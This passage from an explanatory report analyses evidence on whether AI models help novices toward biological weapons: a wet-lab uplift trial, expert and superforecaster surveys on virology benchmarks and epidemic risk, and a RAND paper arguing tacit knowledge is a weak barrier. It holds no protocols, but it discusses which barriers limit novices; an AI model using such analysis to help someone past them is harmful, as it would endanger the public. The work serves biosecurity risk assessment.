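Active Site's results support the lower part of that scale. People learned to pipette in days, and many learned cell culture in weeks, with nobody to teach them. The results give less support to the claim that basic skills are enough, since so few people completed the whole sequence. Most biology graduates and iGEM competitors learned from teachers in working laboratories, so their numbers are evidence that the skills can be taught, but not that people can learn them alone. Jia and colleagues have a stronger point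 about where the difficulty lies, because the cloning mistakes came from a decision made at a computer and not from a lack of tacit hand skill.

Ho and Berg's virologists also thought an attacker would struggle to acquire a suitable laboratory. Active Site's trial cannot test this objection, because it gave participants that kind of laboratory. Anthropic replies that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and that basic equipment is easy to obtain. Jia and colleagues point to community laboratories and to teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. But growing bacteria at home is much easier than running a laboratory for human cells and viruses, so these examples show only that infrastructure is less of a barrier to the easier kinds of work.

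A high infrastructure barrier would reduce uplift but not remove it. Suppose one in ten would-be attackers could get access to a laboratory, and a model raised the success rate of those who did from 5% to 10%. Across all would-be attackers, the rate would rise from 0.5% to 1%. The absolute gain would be a tenth of what it would be in a trial that provides the laboratory, but the relative gain would be the same, since the success rate doubles in both cases. Some people who already work in laboratories would not face the barrier.

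The trial may also understate what models can do for novices. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that others may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. He still regards the trial as evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

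### Would the models of 2026 do better?

By early November 2026, no one had published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. In their reanalysis, which gives some idea of what a repeat might find, they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task.

As a rough calculation, suppose all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had received and followed a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench. About 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who needed the correction may also have been less able at the bench, and some would have ignored good advice. It also covers only one task, not the core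 sequence. Still, correcting a single decision could make the difference between no uplift and a gain of 14 percentage points.

Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, and Righetti would like such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, more than his estimate of $0.4 million for building the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

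A repeat with novices would also leave out experts, who may need the least help. Righetti thinks trials with teams of experts are feasible but will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new. He wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

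## Which expert forecasts proved wrong, and in which direction?

Experts underestimated how soon AI models would match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded these forecasts in two surveys. In the winter of 2024–25, most experts thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. Later that year, a different panel predicted that 27% of the novices with models would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, but only 5.2% did.

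The institute also asked both panels to estimate the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. Nobody can yet say whether those estimates were wrong. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%, so a decade without one would do little to show which figure was more accurate.

### The survey of winter 2024–25

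*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology.

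The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert saw a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then gave a new estimate for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had a particular ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where a model tested in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

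Most experts expected the abilities in these scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

### How o3 compared with teams of virologists

The VCT's original expert baseline came from virologists working alone, and a team is harder to outscore. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy made a $37,000 grant to measure how experts score when they work together.

The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already matched the top-performing group of virologists. The institute dates this result to April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. It also thought models had probably met another of the survey's conditions, which was strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

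The experts were partly wrong about what models could already do. SecureBio had not yet published the VCT when they answered, so they could not look up how models scored on it. TIME reports that they did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, was already testing models for this ability. SecureBio later showed that a model released in February 2024 had beaten the median virologist, and that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile of virologists. Someone who had seen those scores would probably not have expected models to need five more years to match a team.

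### Why 1.5% did not become the experts' new estimate

TIME reported the survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the top team, and a model had now done so. But they had not said that they now put the risk at 1.5%, and they could have given a lower figure without contradicting their earlier answer.

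A conditional forecast is an estimate for an imagined situation, and the forecaster has to fill in the details. The experts expected models to match the top team after 2030, so a match by early 2026 meant imagining AI advances arriving years earlier than they expected. They may well have assumed that such a model could do many other dangerous things. If so, their 1.5% would include the risk from those abilities as well as from good troubleshooting advice.

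Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model that matches the top team has a 50% chance of also being able to guide novices through laboratory work. She puts the yearly risk at 2.7% if it can and 0.3% if it can't. Her conditional forecast is:

0.5 × 2.7% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 1.5%

A model then matches the team, but a laboratory trial finds that models give novices little help. If she lowers the 50% to 10%, her new estimate is:

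0.1 × 2.7% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.54%

She has not contradicted herself, because she now knows something that the original question left open.

The test result should still have raised her estimate if she had learned nothing else. Her 0.3% baseline would already have included some chance that a model would match the team by early 2026, but that chance could not have been more than one in five, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3% and would account for the whole baseline. For someone who thought the event that unlikely, its happening is real news. (This calculation applies to one consistent person. The published figures are medians, which may come from different people.)

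The institute planned to question the same experts again once they knew o3's score, to see whether their estimates had risen as the experts had predicted.

### What safeguards and DNA-order screening might do

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%.

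The researchers then added two kinds of protection. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and guard against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and check for suspicious orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

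That 0.4% estimate is for the influenza scenario. The published summaries give no figure for the effect of safeguards on the 1.5% estimate for the VCT, although coverage of the survey made it easy to read the 0.4% that way. The 0.4% estimate also depends on rules that were not in force when the survey came out. In July 2025, TIME noted that the law did not require DNA companies to screen orders, and a month later OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

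The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model scored well on the VCT and at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza. This order is odd, because the second scenario is much closer to a disaster. The difference may be noise, since the sample was small, or the experts may have given roughly the same answer to any question that described very capable AI. In either case, the 1.5% is a poor measure of how much danger the VCT result adds by itself.

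### Predictions for the laboratory trial

In August 2025, Active Site told the institute about its trial and asked for forecasts of the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each predicted what share of novices would complete the three core tasks with AI models, and what share would do so with only the internet.

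The table compares their median predictions with the result and with the rates Active Site assumed when it planned the trial. The last column is the gap between the two figures in each row.

| Forecaster | Internet only | With models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
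| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists overestimated the most, mainly because they overrated novices. Their median for people with no AI help was more than four times the actual rate. They expected AI to make a proportionally smaller difference than the superforecasters did. Their medians rose from 30% without AI to 40% with it, a 1.33-fold increase, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' high estimate for unaided novices fits poorly with the idea that tacit knowledge keeps novices out, because the people with the most of that knowledge thought novices needed it least. Perhaps they had forgotten how much they learned from colleagues, or had in mind the students they supervise, who can ask for help.

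The trial was small, so chance might explain some of the error, but the panel clearly overestimated how many more novices would succeed with models. The upper limit of the trial's 95% confidence interval is a gain of 6.9 percentage points, and every predicted gain in the table is larger, although the superforecasters' is only slightly larger. The panel may not have been wrong about the relative effect. The whole panel's medians imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is below the confidence interval's upper limit of 2.62 times.

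There is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than experts do. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts to test how stable the ranking was, the groups ranked in the same order more than 75% of the time. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about the near future from an earlier tournament run by the institute, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

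### How the result changed estimates of risk

Before the panel learned the result, its median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. The baseline in the earlier survey was also 0.3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the panel and the question differed. Superforecasters made up a larger share of this panel, and an outbreak counted if it caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues included accidental releases as well as deliberate ones.

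Even so, the 0.3% is the best available evidence that 1.5% is not the new expert view. The panel answered months after SecureBio published o3's scores. If specialists and forecasters had generally accepted a fivefold increase, the panel should have given a much higher figure, especially because it used a broader definition of an outbreak.

The panel's forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

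Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and went down to 0.10%. Because everyone had also seen the other forecasts, the trial's results may not explain all of the change.

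The panel lowered its forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus considerably more than its forecasts of an outbreak. A small reduction in the outbreak forecasts seems reasonable, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from trained people, whom the trial did not study. Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the earlier survey, wrote for METR that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. He thought its other main benefit was measuring how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

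The panel thought a different result would change the outbreak risk. When forecasters imagined a repeat in which 5% of the internet group and 25% of the model group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk estimate. When they imagined half of the participants succeeding, the median was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave when it imagined half of non-experts making influenza.

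Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. This range measures how closely the forecasters agreed, and each of them may have been much less certain about their own forecast.

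These forecasts could turn out too low. The forecasters assumed that laboratory success would rise slowly, as the earlier panel had assumed test scores would. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task, and if only a few more people succeeded at cloning, the rate could easily rise above 7%.

### What the two mistakes have in common

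A single belief could have produced both errors, even though the experts underestimated the models in one case and overestimated them in the other. Suppose someone believes that any model that can match top virologists on a troubleshooting test can also coach a beginner through the work. Because coaching a beginner is hard, that person will expect models to take many years to match the virologists' score. Once a model does, the same person will expect beginners who use it to do well in the laboratory.

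AI models reached the score earlier than experts had forecast, but without the laboratory benefit. This explanation fits the numbers, but the institute surveyed two different panels, and the published results do not include the panelists' reasons. The later panel may instead have overreacted to the news about o3.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by basing their conditions on something closer to an attack than a test score. Righetti (2025) did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for epidemics caused by one person or a very small group. He put the current risk at 0.15% a year and estimated that it would rise to 1.0% if AI passed two thresholds. First, in a randomised trial, AI would have to enable an extra 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in STEM subjects to make a virus as complex as influenza. Second, an expert panel would have to judge that AI had helped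 people produce "satisfactory" attack plans, in an exercise like RAND's from 2024.

Active Site's result suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not reached the laboratory threshold. Even the top of its confidence interval was below a ten-point gain, and its tasks were simpler than making influenza. Righetti's thresholds are clear, but his risk figures are very uncertain. His higher estimate of 1.0% has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, and the eleven people who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6%.

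### The RAND paper that put the risk higher

The trial led some forecasters to lower their estimates, but a RAND paper pointed to greater risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published in final form on 31 December 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models released in 2024 could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. A 2024 RAND study by Mouton and colleagues had found that the models of summer 2023 did not measurably help people plan an attack. Different researchers wrote the two papers and used different methods, so the later paper does not show that Mouton and colleagues changed their minds.

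Brent and McKelvey argue that developers underestimate the risk in their safety assessments because they assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge and use benchmarks that miss much of the help a model can give to both novices and skilled people.

Their case against tacit knowledge as a barrier starts from its definition. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, explains that they use the term for technical knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Once someone does, it is no longer tacit. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate abilities and argue that a model could explain each of them. They call the parts of a project that a model can describe "elements of success" and want new benchmarks to test models on them.

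They support this with the historical case of an attacker who taught himself a demanding technical process without scientific training, and with earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures. They also questioned three models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged their guidance accurate.

The historical case is good evidence that a determined person can succeed without formal training. It does little to show that AI models provide uplift, because the attacker learned from the internet years before chatbots existed. If the internet was enough for him, a model would have had less to add. One success also doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

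The conversations with models included no comparison with the internet, an omission Peppin and colleagues had criticised in the MIT classroom exercise. They show what the models could explain to Brent and McKelvey, but not what a novice would have asked or whether a novice could have followed the answers. The Virginia essay raises a related doubt, that AI might only make the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy". Even complete instructions would leave other obstacles, since biological knowledge is, as Peppin and colleagues put it, "only one part of a biorisk chain".

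Later studies support part of the argument. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks suggest that models can supply a good deal of expertise through text. Active Site's results for pipetting and cell culture also suggest that many people overrate hand skill as a barrier, as Brent and McKelvey argued.

The bad cloning advice that Hong and colleagues reported fits Brent and McKelvey's view of the models less well. Most of the models in that trial were newer than the three Brent and McKelvey had questioned, and a model can explain entirely in words which DNA to choose.
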